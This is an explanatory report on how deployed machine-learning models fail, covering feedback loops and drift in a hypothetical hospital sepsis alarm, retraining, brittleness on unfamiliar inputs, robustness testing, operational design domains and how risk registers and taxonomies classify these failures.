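In the invented hospital, the alarm lowers the rate of sepsis from 5% to 3%, an effect of −2 percentage points, and it flags 13.5% of patients. Dividing −2 by 13.5 gives −14.8%, and subtracting that from the measured 14.8% restores the original 29.6%. A real hospital does not know the size of this effect. It has to estimate how well the treatment works from patients whom doctors chose to treat, assuming that it has accounted for every relevant difference between them and those they did not treat, which nobody can test. A hospital could instead withhold the alarm from randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once staff rely on it.

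Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts survival with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model, which then predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. The sepsis alarm could have a milder effect of this kind, because it may prompt doctors to order the antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

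A model's accuracy after release therefore does not show whether it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple case in which a hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now uses a model to decide. If the hospital treated no one before and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in the model's AUROC means the change helped patients, and a rise means it harmed them. If it treated everyone before and now treats only high-risk patients, the reverse is true. A fall then means harm because low-risk patients have lost a treatment that worked. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for these decisions, because its probabilities could stay correct only if acting on them did not change outcomes.

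The same problem affects new models trained on old records. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, tested how well age and haemoglobin each predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Age predicted it fairly well, but haemoglobin did no better than chance, even though low haemoglobin can be a sign of dangerous bleeding. They attribute this to doctors treating bleeding successfully, so that those patients appear in the records as people who were never in danger. A model trained on such data may learn to identify patients who will die regardless of treatment and overlook those whom treatment could save.

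### Do all models decay?

Vela and colleagues found that 91% of the models they tested got worse with age, which seems close to a general rule. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, giving 128 combinations. They ran 20,000 simulated releases, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a randomly chosen later date.

The 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in one city. All the models predicted quantities, such as tomorrow's share price, and none diagnosed patients or assessed loans. The paper gives no threshold for counting a model as degraded. Share prices are also an unusually hard test for some of these models. A random forest, one of the four types, predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it cannot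 predict a price higher than any in its training year. If the share price keeps rising above that level, the model's errors must grow.

The average error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on P(X,Y), so if the error keeps growing, the data must have changed, perhaps too subtly to see on a chart. Vela and colleagues argue instead that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. That result is useful when choosing a model, but it does not show that models age without drift. Decay requires drift, though some models stay accurate despite it, as the linear model did.

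The pandemic tested models more severely, and some researchers have measured its effect on models in real use. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied it to the records of more than seven million veterans and flagged the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged patients who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives a year. The model still identified about 48% of all cases, and its AUROC was stable.

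Prior shift probably caused most of this decline. The share of veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the odds formula above predicts that this alone would have cut the share of correct flags to about 14.9%. Kolla and colleagues found that several inputs, such as the number of office visits and hospital stays, had also changed during the pandemic, but leaving the most affected inputs out of the model did not reduce the drift. They found no significant drift on any measure between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic.

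Other models fared worse in the same period. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model that issued 43% more alerts in the early months of the pandemic, until staff temporarily disabled it. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes models that predict death after surgery at a single hospital. Some models' AUROC hardly changed, but their balance between predicting deaths and raising false alarms became drastically worse. Only about 1% of the patients died, so the AUROC mostly reflected how well the models ranked survivors.

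Two other studies are easier to judge because in each, the researchers spent years following one fixed model that forecasts how many emergency patients will need a hospital bed. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 records from a hospital near Perth, including each patient's urgency on the five-step Australasian Triage Scale. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than in training, but its calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047 and its forecasts were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The worst quarter was early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major Covid wave.

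The decline was steeper in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. Without updates, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. In both studies, as in Kopanitsa's, a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have underestimated the problem or noticed it late.

Some models have continued to perform well over time. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* reports that a model predicting death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.84 on later patients and stayed calibrated across the pandemic without any adjustment. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that a live hospital warning system was still performing stably in September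 2025, eight months after the planned evaluation ended. Both results deserve some caution because the teams that built the models also wrote the reports, and the eight-month extension was informal. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports that a live model's AUROC fell slightly but the model remained accurate.

Outside medicine, the speed of decay varies even more. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a model that predicts which questions on an online forum will attract attention. In 52 weeks, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In *Drift Happens* (2026), by contrast, models that sort research papers by subject lost only 2.5% to 2.9% of their performance on later papers. The vocabulary of a scientific field is much more stable than the interests of forum users,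 which change within months.

A model's accuracy can also decline unevenly. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts for 16 series of computer processor and memory use and found no gradual decline common to all of them. Some forecasts suddenly got worse, and those for one machine later improved without retraining, apparently because its workload had come to resemble the training data.

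Not all models decay, then, at least over the few years these studies cover. The evidence fits well with the weaker claim that any model may decay and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. None of these studies drew a random sample of models in use, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many deployed models get worse. Researchers who study drift also have reason to choose settings where they expect to find it, and the pandemic fell in the middle of most of the clinical studies.

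### Does retraining help?

Retraining worked fairly well for the bed forecasts. At the hospital near Perth, it cut the average error from 7.4 beds a day to between 4.0 and 4.5, and retraining every quarter was no better than retraining every six months. But the error of the retrained models still grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that the models gave too little weight to recent changes because each retraining also used all the earlier data. In the paediatric study, weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 in 2024 and reduced the bed error to 1.8. Monthly retraining did about as well.

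But both studies used old records, and no one had acted on the forecasts. The model could not affect whether a patient needed a bed, so the ground truth was sound. The ground truth for the sepsis alarm would not be, because doctors act on the alarm. The 120 patients whom doctors treated in time would enter the new training data as patients without sepsis, and the retrained model would score readings like theirs as fairly safe. Next year it might give no alarm for similar patients, who would then go untreated for longer. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this "performative bias".

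Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), estimated how much predictive models could degrade when doctors' use of them changes the data used for later training. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting, with varying success, on a model that predicts death. When they retrained the model once on the altered outcomes and set it to catch 90% of deaths, as before, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%. The death model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when they trained it after doctors had begun to use a different model, for kidney injury. These are simulations, and the size of the loss depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

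Retraining also needs recent ground truth, which may take weeks to arrive. Vela and colleagues warn that a retrained model can lose things it had learned or settle on worse parameters, and they note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided automatic retraining for such reasons. A regulator may also have to approve the new version.

Adjusting a model's baseline risk is sometimes enough to correct for drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020, distinguishes "level drift", in which all the predicted risks are too high or too low, from "structural drift", in which individual risk factors gain or lose importance. Of 37 risk factors, 15 had a significantly different association with death in the later years. The model built from the 37 factors still ranked patients well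 because these changes partly cancelled out, and it needed only a new baseline risk. This adjustment changes one number, so it is easier to check than a full retraining.

However, it does not fix drift that the model itself causes. If the sepsis alarm seems to overestimate risk because doctors have prevented half of the cases it catches, lowering its baseline would also silence some of the alarms that prompted them to act. Before adjusting or retraining it, the hospital would need to know which patients had an alarm and what staff did in response. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model was used for later models to remain workable.

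## Brittleness on unfamiliar inputs

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance on inputs that differ only modestly from those used to build and test a system. A model that performs equally badly on all inputs is therefore inaccurate but not brittle. A brittle model can have high average accuracy, because the average mostly reflects familiar inputs. Unlike drift, which takes time, brittleness can cause failures on a model's first day in use, when it is applied to patients, machines or conditions that its developers' data barely covered.

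Brittleness also differs from deliberate attack, in which someone searches for the most damaging change to an input, such as a few altered pixels that nobody would notice. A brittle model fails on inputs that ordinary work produces. Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats the two separately. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it covers attacks under cybersecurity.

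In the invented hospital, one ward might use its own bedside blood analyser, whose readings differ slightly from those of the central laboratory. The alarm catches 3 of that ward's 15 sepsis cases a year, compared with 237 of 285, or 83%, on all the other wards. Across the hospital it catches 240 of 300, the same 80% as in testing, even though it misses four out of five cases on the ward with its own analyser.

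An ordinary held-out test would probably not reveal this. A random fifth of one year's records contains about 60 sepsis cases, only three of them from the ward. An alarm that worked properly there, with a sensitivity of 80%, would still miss at least two of the three about 10% of the time, so a tester could reasonably attribute two misses to chance. Over a full year, such an alarm would have only about a one in a million chance of missing 12 or more of the ward's 15 cases, but a tester would have to sort the results by ward to notice that many misses there. If a second hospital used the same analyser on every ward, the alarm would catch only about 60 of its 300 cases.

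### Where brittleness comes from

Training favours any pattern that predicts the answer in the training data, whether or not it has much to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions.

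A model could classify the training pictures equally well by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could score fairly well using only the rate of pneumonia there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

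The easiest shortcut for a model trained on hospital records is to rely on signs of what the doctor already suspects. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites models that used only administrative data and the activity of care teams from about 42.9 million hospital stays. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published results of models that had the full records. The usual check for data leakage looks for information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. A sepsis alarm that treats a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign would pass this check, because the order was already in the record.

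Epic's first sepsis model seems to have relied on such signals, since it did slightly worse than chance when researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment. The updated model is much better in this respect. Yang and colleagues report that its AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Doctors may suspect sepsis before they order anything, so the result does not prove that the model detects it before they do.

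A second cause of brittleness is that the training data may not determine which of several good rules a model learns. For example, two blood markers might nearly always rise together in the training patients with sepsis. Two training runs with different random starting points could then produce one alarm that depends mainly on the first marker and another that depends mainly on the second. If both catch 80% of cases in testing, the hospital cannot tell from the test results which one it has bought. But if the ward's analyser misreads the second marker, only the second alarm will fail there.

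D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong test results. To show that such models can behave differently in use, they trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on altered ones.

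Medical models showed similar results. The performance of ten models for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't been trained on than on the standard test. The same researchers trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from the records of US veterans, then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The models did worse, and their scores spread further apart. Many predictions crossed the alarm threshold, and the patients affected mostly differed from model to model.

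This kind of failure needs a different remedy from a shortcut that the data favour. If position predicts the answer as well as shape does and is easier to learn, every network will tend to learn position, so the developers need different data. If the flaw depends on the random starting point, they can train several models and keep one that passes a test on the changed inputs, but retraining could bring the flaw back. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of such a test applies to one trained model and not to the method that produced it. A hospital that retrains its alarm to correct for drift would therefore have to test it again on the unusual ward.

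Rare cases are a third cause. Training reduces a model's total error, and a small group contributes little to the total. If the invented alarm missed all 15 sepsis cases on the odd ward instead of 12, its overall sensitivity would fall only from 80% to 79%. Catching three more cases on other wards would make up for it.

### Tests under changed conditions

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors for self-driving cars on 12,424 images of clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without further training. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. Scores fell by 50% to 63% at night but by no more than 3% in fog. YOLO11m, the best detector in clear weather, lost the following shares of its score there.

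| Object | Examples in training | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Person | 16,784 | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 52% | 58% | 78% |

The losses are generally larger for objects with fewer training examples. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to the objects' size and structure and to the lighting, but a bus is bigger than a car, so rarity in the training data is probably part of the explanation. The night figures for trucks and buses are rough because the images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The bad-weather images came from a different collection than the clear ones, which may have added to the losses, but the detectors did well on fog images from that same bad-weather collection, so darkness probably mattered more than the change of source.

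AI tools that diagnose cancer from tissue slides can be unreliable on slides from unfamiliar laboratories, because laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it with different machines. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten general-purpose models that developers use as a base for diagnostic tools. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could identify which hospital a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy using the outputs of nine of the ten models. The models' diagnostic errors often traced back to similar-looking slides from the same hospital.

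Developers have since made these models much less sensitive to the hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used slides of the same tissue under 13 staining methods and seven scanners. The researchers adjusted seven models so that the same spot of tissue gave similar outputs whatever the stain or scanner, while different spots gave different outputs. They measured the effect with a robustness index:

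RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

Among the images that the model treats as most similar to a given slide image, SO counts those with the same diagnosis or tissue type from another hospital. OS counts those with a different diagnosis or tissue type from the same hospital. An index below 0.5 means that the hospital has more influence than the biology. The index rose for all seven models, from 0.47 to 0.84 for the weakest and from 0.86 to 0.91 for the strongest, while average accuracy on the same images hardly changed.

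The researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training, which may make the result look better than it is. But the models also improved on scanners and stains that the researchers had kept out of training. When the scanner changed, the models picked out the matching piece of tissue from 256 candidates 75–98% of the time before the adjustment and at least 99% of the time afterwards. When the stain changed, their accuracy rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. However, several models became less well calibrated on other tasks, so a developer would need to recheck their probabilities.

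Other fixes look promising. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used a large model to label real bad-weather images, because labeling them by hand would take too long, and found that training on them substantially improved a standard detector. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that simulates changed conditions for a medical model and suggests remedies, which recovered some of the lost performance. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than half a dollar.

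Large language models can be brittle too. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on multiple-choice medical questions with images. Clinicians had agreed that 175 of the questions required the image to work out the answer. On these, GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. The 38% score shows that the questions contain clues, but a student who knew which diagnoses are common might also beat 20%.

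In another test, whose result is harder to attribute to other causes, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a model that based its answers on the images should not have lost so much accuracy. Newer models did modestly better than older ones, even on the stricter tests. All six models are now at least a year old.

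### Measuring robustness

One response to brittleness is to measure it. The AI RMF describes robustness as a goal across a broad range of conditions, including unanticipated uses, and calls for systems to behave in ways that limit harm to people in unexpected settings, but it does not give a test. The ISO/IEC 24029 series fills part of this gap for neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) reviews existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still an ISO/IEC draft.

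A formal proof of robustness covers every input within a stated distance of a given one. Let x be a patient's readings, and let ε_i be the largest error that the tester wants to allow in reading i. The alarm is robust for this patient if it gives the same result for every set of readings x′ with

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i for every i

It is easy to check whether errors in the readings could change the result of a simple alarm that multiplies each reading by a weight w_i and adds up the results. If each reading is off by at most ε_i, the score can move by at most Σ |w_i| ε_i. If that limit is 5 points and the alarm fires above 50, a patient who scores 58 will set it off despite any such errors, but one who scores 53 might not. For a neural network, software has to work out such limits layer by layer, which is much harder when the network is large.

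Statistical methods replace the proof with sampling. A tester makes random changes to the readings and counts how often the alarm's result changes. If p is the true chance of a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand.

Both kinds of result apply only to the changes that the tester chose, so a claim that a system is "robust" means little unless those changes are specified. If the tester allowed for errors of 2% and the ward's analyser reads 20% low, neither the proof nor the 3,000 trials apply to the ward. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on mathematical reasoning models, states that nobody can feasibly determine a model's robustness to all possible changes. It therefore asks whether a model copes with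 a set of changes that the organisers define beforehand.

Summary scores can also mislead. Mahin and colleagues divided each detector's average score in bad conditions by its score in clear weather. Faster R-CNN came first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75. Yet YOLO11m scored higher in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Its ratio was lower only because its clear-weather score was also higher. The ratio also hides the fact that YOLO11m lost more than half its performance at night, so a buyer would do better to ask for the actual score in each condition.

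### Limiting where a system may be used

The other response is to restrict a system to conditions in which someone has shown that it works. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives limits on weather, geography and time of day as examples. The idea has spread to other industries. For a railway system that inspects photographs of parts, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a domain that experts defined by image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres.

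Driving safety also has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers functions that the designers specified inadequately or that do not perform well enough, such as a camera that has no fault but cannot recognise a bus in the dark. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The grid below shows how this might look for the sepsis alarm.

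| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The ward's analyser, after someone has compared its readings with the laboratory's | Adult patients on wards that use the central laboratory |
| Unknown | The same analyser before anyone has compared them | A new brand of thermometer that nobody has tested but that gives the same readings |

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard requires developers to show that a vehicle behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Developers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness, and then redesign the system or restrict its use.

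Once the hospital knows about the analyser, it could exclude the ward from the alarm's domain. The alarm would catch 237 of 285 cases where it still ran. The hospital would lose three detections a year on the excluded ward, but nurses there would no longer assume a patient was safe because the alarm hadn't sounded. It might be better to convert the analyser's readings to the laboratory's scale and test the alarm again. Both options require the hospital to discover the problem first, and the grid includes no method for doing so other than looking for it.

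Robotaxis show how hard it can be to keep a system within its domain. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already recalled thousands of vehicles after several drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. An open freeway can become a construction site overnight, so a car has to detect the change itself.

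Days before the November recalls, California's motor vehicle regulator narrowed the operating domain of Waymo's cars by barring them from state freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. The ban is crude but easy to enforce, because software can determine from a map whether a car is on a freeway.

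### Is a stated domain enough?

The main objection to relying on a domain is that people often use machine learning where they cannot write down the rules. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most learned models exist because engineers had no complete specification of the conditions, so they trained the model on examples instead. For example, engineers who could list everything that makes a photograph of a runway readable might not need a neural network to read it.

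A model may also have learned less than its stated domain covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a system that reads European traffic signs. An engineer can say in advance that a Chinese sign is outside the system's domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes inputs that fall within the stated domain from inputs that resemble the development data, and recommends that a system check for both. A domain of "adult inpatients at this hospital" would include the ward with the odd analyser, so checking inputs against that domain alone would not protect the ward's patients.

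Developers can instead try to draw the boundary from the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses a fixed mathematical procedure to build a region around the examples a system has seen. It avoids using a neural network to detect unfamiliar inputs because that network would also need training, safety evidence and its own operational domain.

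A sepsis model called COMPOSER accepts this complication. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, gave it a module that compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. In the simplest version of this method, called conformal prediction, a program measures how unusual the new patient is and calculates

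p = (number of stored examples at least as unusual + 1) ÷ (number of stored examples + 1)

When nine of 999 stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 1%. If the developers have set the cut-off at 5%, the model labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

The team trained and tested COMPOSER on data from 515,720 patients at two US health systems. Between 75% and 86% of the predictions passed the check. In intensive care, the model rejected 25% to 28% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 12% to 14% for those with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant prediction rejected. At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network, though it differed from that network in other ways too.

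*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 17% in relative terms after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER. The departments introduced it as part of a quality improvement programme, so other changes may have contributed, and nobody knows how much COMPOSER's rejection of unfamiliar cases helped. The 2021 version was not designed for general wards, where staff take readings less often.

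A check of this kind would work on the odd ward only if the analyser's readings looked unusual in combination. A modest shift in the readings could make each patient look like a healthier one, and the check would then raise no alarm. It is also unclear what a nurse should do with an "indeterminate" label. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating patients with too little data, who may need more blood tests, from the rest. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, since a sudden rise could prompt the hospital to look for a cause such as a new analyser.

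## How risk registers and taxonomies classify these failures

A hospital uses a risk register to record each way its sepsis alarm could fail, in a form that someone will act on. Staff can come up with the entries themselves or draw them from a risk taxonomy, a general set of categories that researchers, companies and standards bodies publish. Published taxonomies differ in where they place drift and brittleness, and a hospital that copies their labels can end up with entries that staff can't rate and that no one is responsible for.

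### A register entry for drift

Steimers and Schneider (2022) note in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that people usually describe a risk by its cause, the events that may follow, their impact and their probability. A working register must also show who is responsible, how they would notice the problem and what they would do about it. The NIST guidance *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes registers, which list an organisation's risks, and "risk detail records", which hold more about each one. The record below covers the new drug that hides the usual signs of sepsis.

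| Field | What it holds | Entry for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What could set off the event | Doctors adopt a drug that reduces inflammation, so some patients develop sepsis without the usual signs (concept drift) |
| Event | What would happen to the system | Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and nobody notices for a year |
| Consequence | The harm that would follow | More patients with sepsis get no alarm, and some get treatment late |
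| Existing controls | What already limits the harm | Nurses' routine checks |
| Likelihood | Chance of the event | 20% a year (assumed) |
| Severity | Size of the consequence | 60 extra missed cases over the year (assumes the fall to 60%) |
| Owner | One person who must act | The doctor who leads the sepsis team and can switch the alarm off |
| Indicator | A measurement that would reveal the event | Monthly count of sepsis cases without an alarm, normally about five |
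| Trigger | The level at which the owner must act | Nine or more in a month |
| Response | What the owner will do | Warn the wards, find out what the missed patients have in common, then adjust or refit the alarm |
| Remaining risk | Expected loss with the response in place | 2 extra missed cases a year, down from 12 (assumes a fix within two months) |

The last row comes from multiplying four numbers:

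expected extra missed cases = p × N × (s₀ − s₁) × t

p is the yearly chance of the event, N is the number of sepsis cases a year, s₀ and s₁ are the alarm's sensitivity before and after the event, and t is the number of years until someone fixes the problem. If nobody notices for a year, the result is 0.2 × 300 × 0.2 × 1, or 12. If the hospital finds and fixes the problem in two months, t is 1/6 and the result is 2.

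The 300 cases and the original 80% describe the alarm at release, but the 20% chance, the fall to 60% and both durations are assumptions. The 20% is the hardest to defend because the hospital has no long record of similar drugs. If the true chance were 40%, the two results would be 24 and 4. The response would still remove five-sixths of the loss, because it shortens t and doesn't affect whether doctors adopt the drug. The results are counts of missing alarms, not deaths, since nurses would catch some of these patients anyway.

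The indicator is the number of missed cases because measured sensitivity also falls when doctors act on alarms in time to prevent sepsis. Preventing those cases doesn't change the number missed.

The trigger of nine missed cases a month is a compromise between false alarms and delay. With 25 sepsis cases a month and a sensitivity of 80%, chance would produce nine or more missed cases about once in 21 months, so the owner would sometimes investigate when sensitivity had not fallen. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the count would reach nine in about 73% of months. The owner would then wait 1.4 months on average for the trigger, and if the investigation and repair took another month, the remaining risk would be 2.4 missed cases a year. It might be simpler and more effective for the hospital's pharmacists to tell the owner before doctors start using any drug that affects temperature or blood counts.

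A register usually also records the type of response. SaltyCloud's *Managing an IT Security Risk Register, 2025 Complete Guide* lists four types: mitigate, accept, avoid and transfer. The response in the sepsis entry is to mitigate. Switching the alarm off would avoid the risk, but the hospital would lose 240 detections a year to prevent an expected loss of 12. Insurance could transfer the cost of a lawsuit but not the harm to a patient.

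Steimers and Schneider cite ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to writing safety standards, which ranks mitigations in order of preference. Designers should make the system inherently safe if they can, add safeguards if they can't, and inform users if neither is possible. Here, the supplier could build a model that depends less on temperature, the hospital could count missed cases, and the wards could warn nurses not to rely on the alarm for patients who take the drug. Counting missed cases is only a safeguard, so the entry should also record whether anyone has asked the supplier for a better design.

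Someone must then decide whether two missed cases a year is acceptable. Steimers and Schneider put this decision at the start of the process, before anyone has identified the risks. That makes it harder for a hospital to raise the acceptable number afterwards to fit its results.

### Where four taxonomies put drift and brittleness

Only one of four well-known taxonomies, by Steimers and Schneider, explicitly mentions drift. Steimers and Schneider, who worked for the German social accident insurance system, listed eight sources of AI risk for workplace safety. Three concern ethics: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its surroundings, poor transparency, security, hardware, and immature technology. They list data drift and concept drift under complexity, as causes of a model's decline.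 Their example of concept drift is a model that uses a distance sensor to decide how close a worker may come to a machine. If someone speeds up the machine, the same sensor reading no longer means that the worker is safe.

Brittleness appears under the same heading, though not by that name. Steimers and Schneider say a system must stay reliable when its inputs change slightly. They warn that a model built to find people in social network photographs may not recognise workers in protective equipment. However, they also count poorly chosen training data as data drift. A model with that flaw fails on its first day, before anything has changed, so its owner should look for better data rather than a recent change that might explain the failure.

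Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The project, based at MIT, sorts them by "domain" into 24 subdomains. Both failures belong in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", but drift is only implied there. In a preprint of the same work, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe four ways in which a system can fail under this heading:

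- It lacks a skill that the task requires.
- It meets data or conditions that its developers did not anticipate in training.
- It cannot handle noise, invalid inputs or attacks.
- Its designers made a mistake or overlooked something.

Brittleness fits the description of unanticipated conditions almost exactly, since the preprint mentions skills that a system learned "in a fragile way". An alarm that has drifted also meets conditions its developers did not anticipate, but the description does not refer to conditions that were normal at release and changed later. The subdomain is also very broad. It held 9% of the risks in the preprint's database, more than any other subdomain, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 253 incidents under it. A hospital cannot tell from that number how many involved drift.

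The MIT project also sorts risks by who caused them, whether anyone intended the result, and whether they arose before or after release. The new drug's effect on the alarm is clearly unintentional and comes after release, but it is harder to say who caused it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the cause as "AI" or "human" depending on whose decision or action led to the risk. Here the alarm gave the wrong result, doctors chose the drug, and managers failed to check, so the best answer is probably "Other", which covers ambiguous cases.

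Brittleness is hard to classify by timing because developers create the weakness before release and patients are harmed by it afterwards. Two entries from the MIT database, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, show how much the coding can vary within subdomain 7.3. An entry on harm from "incompetent systems" is coded as AI, unintentional and after release, while an entry on a procedural risk is coded as human, unintentional and before release.

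ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk, keeps objectives and risk sources in separate annexes. In a talk on the standard, Deussen (2022) distinguished what AI risks are "related to", such as safety and robustness, from what they are "caused by". According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, there are seven headings for sources:

- complexity of environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
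- level of automation
- machine learning
- system hardware
- system life cycle
- technology readiness

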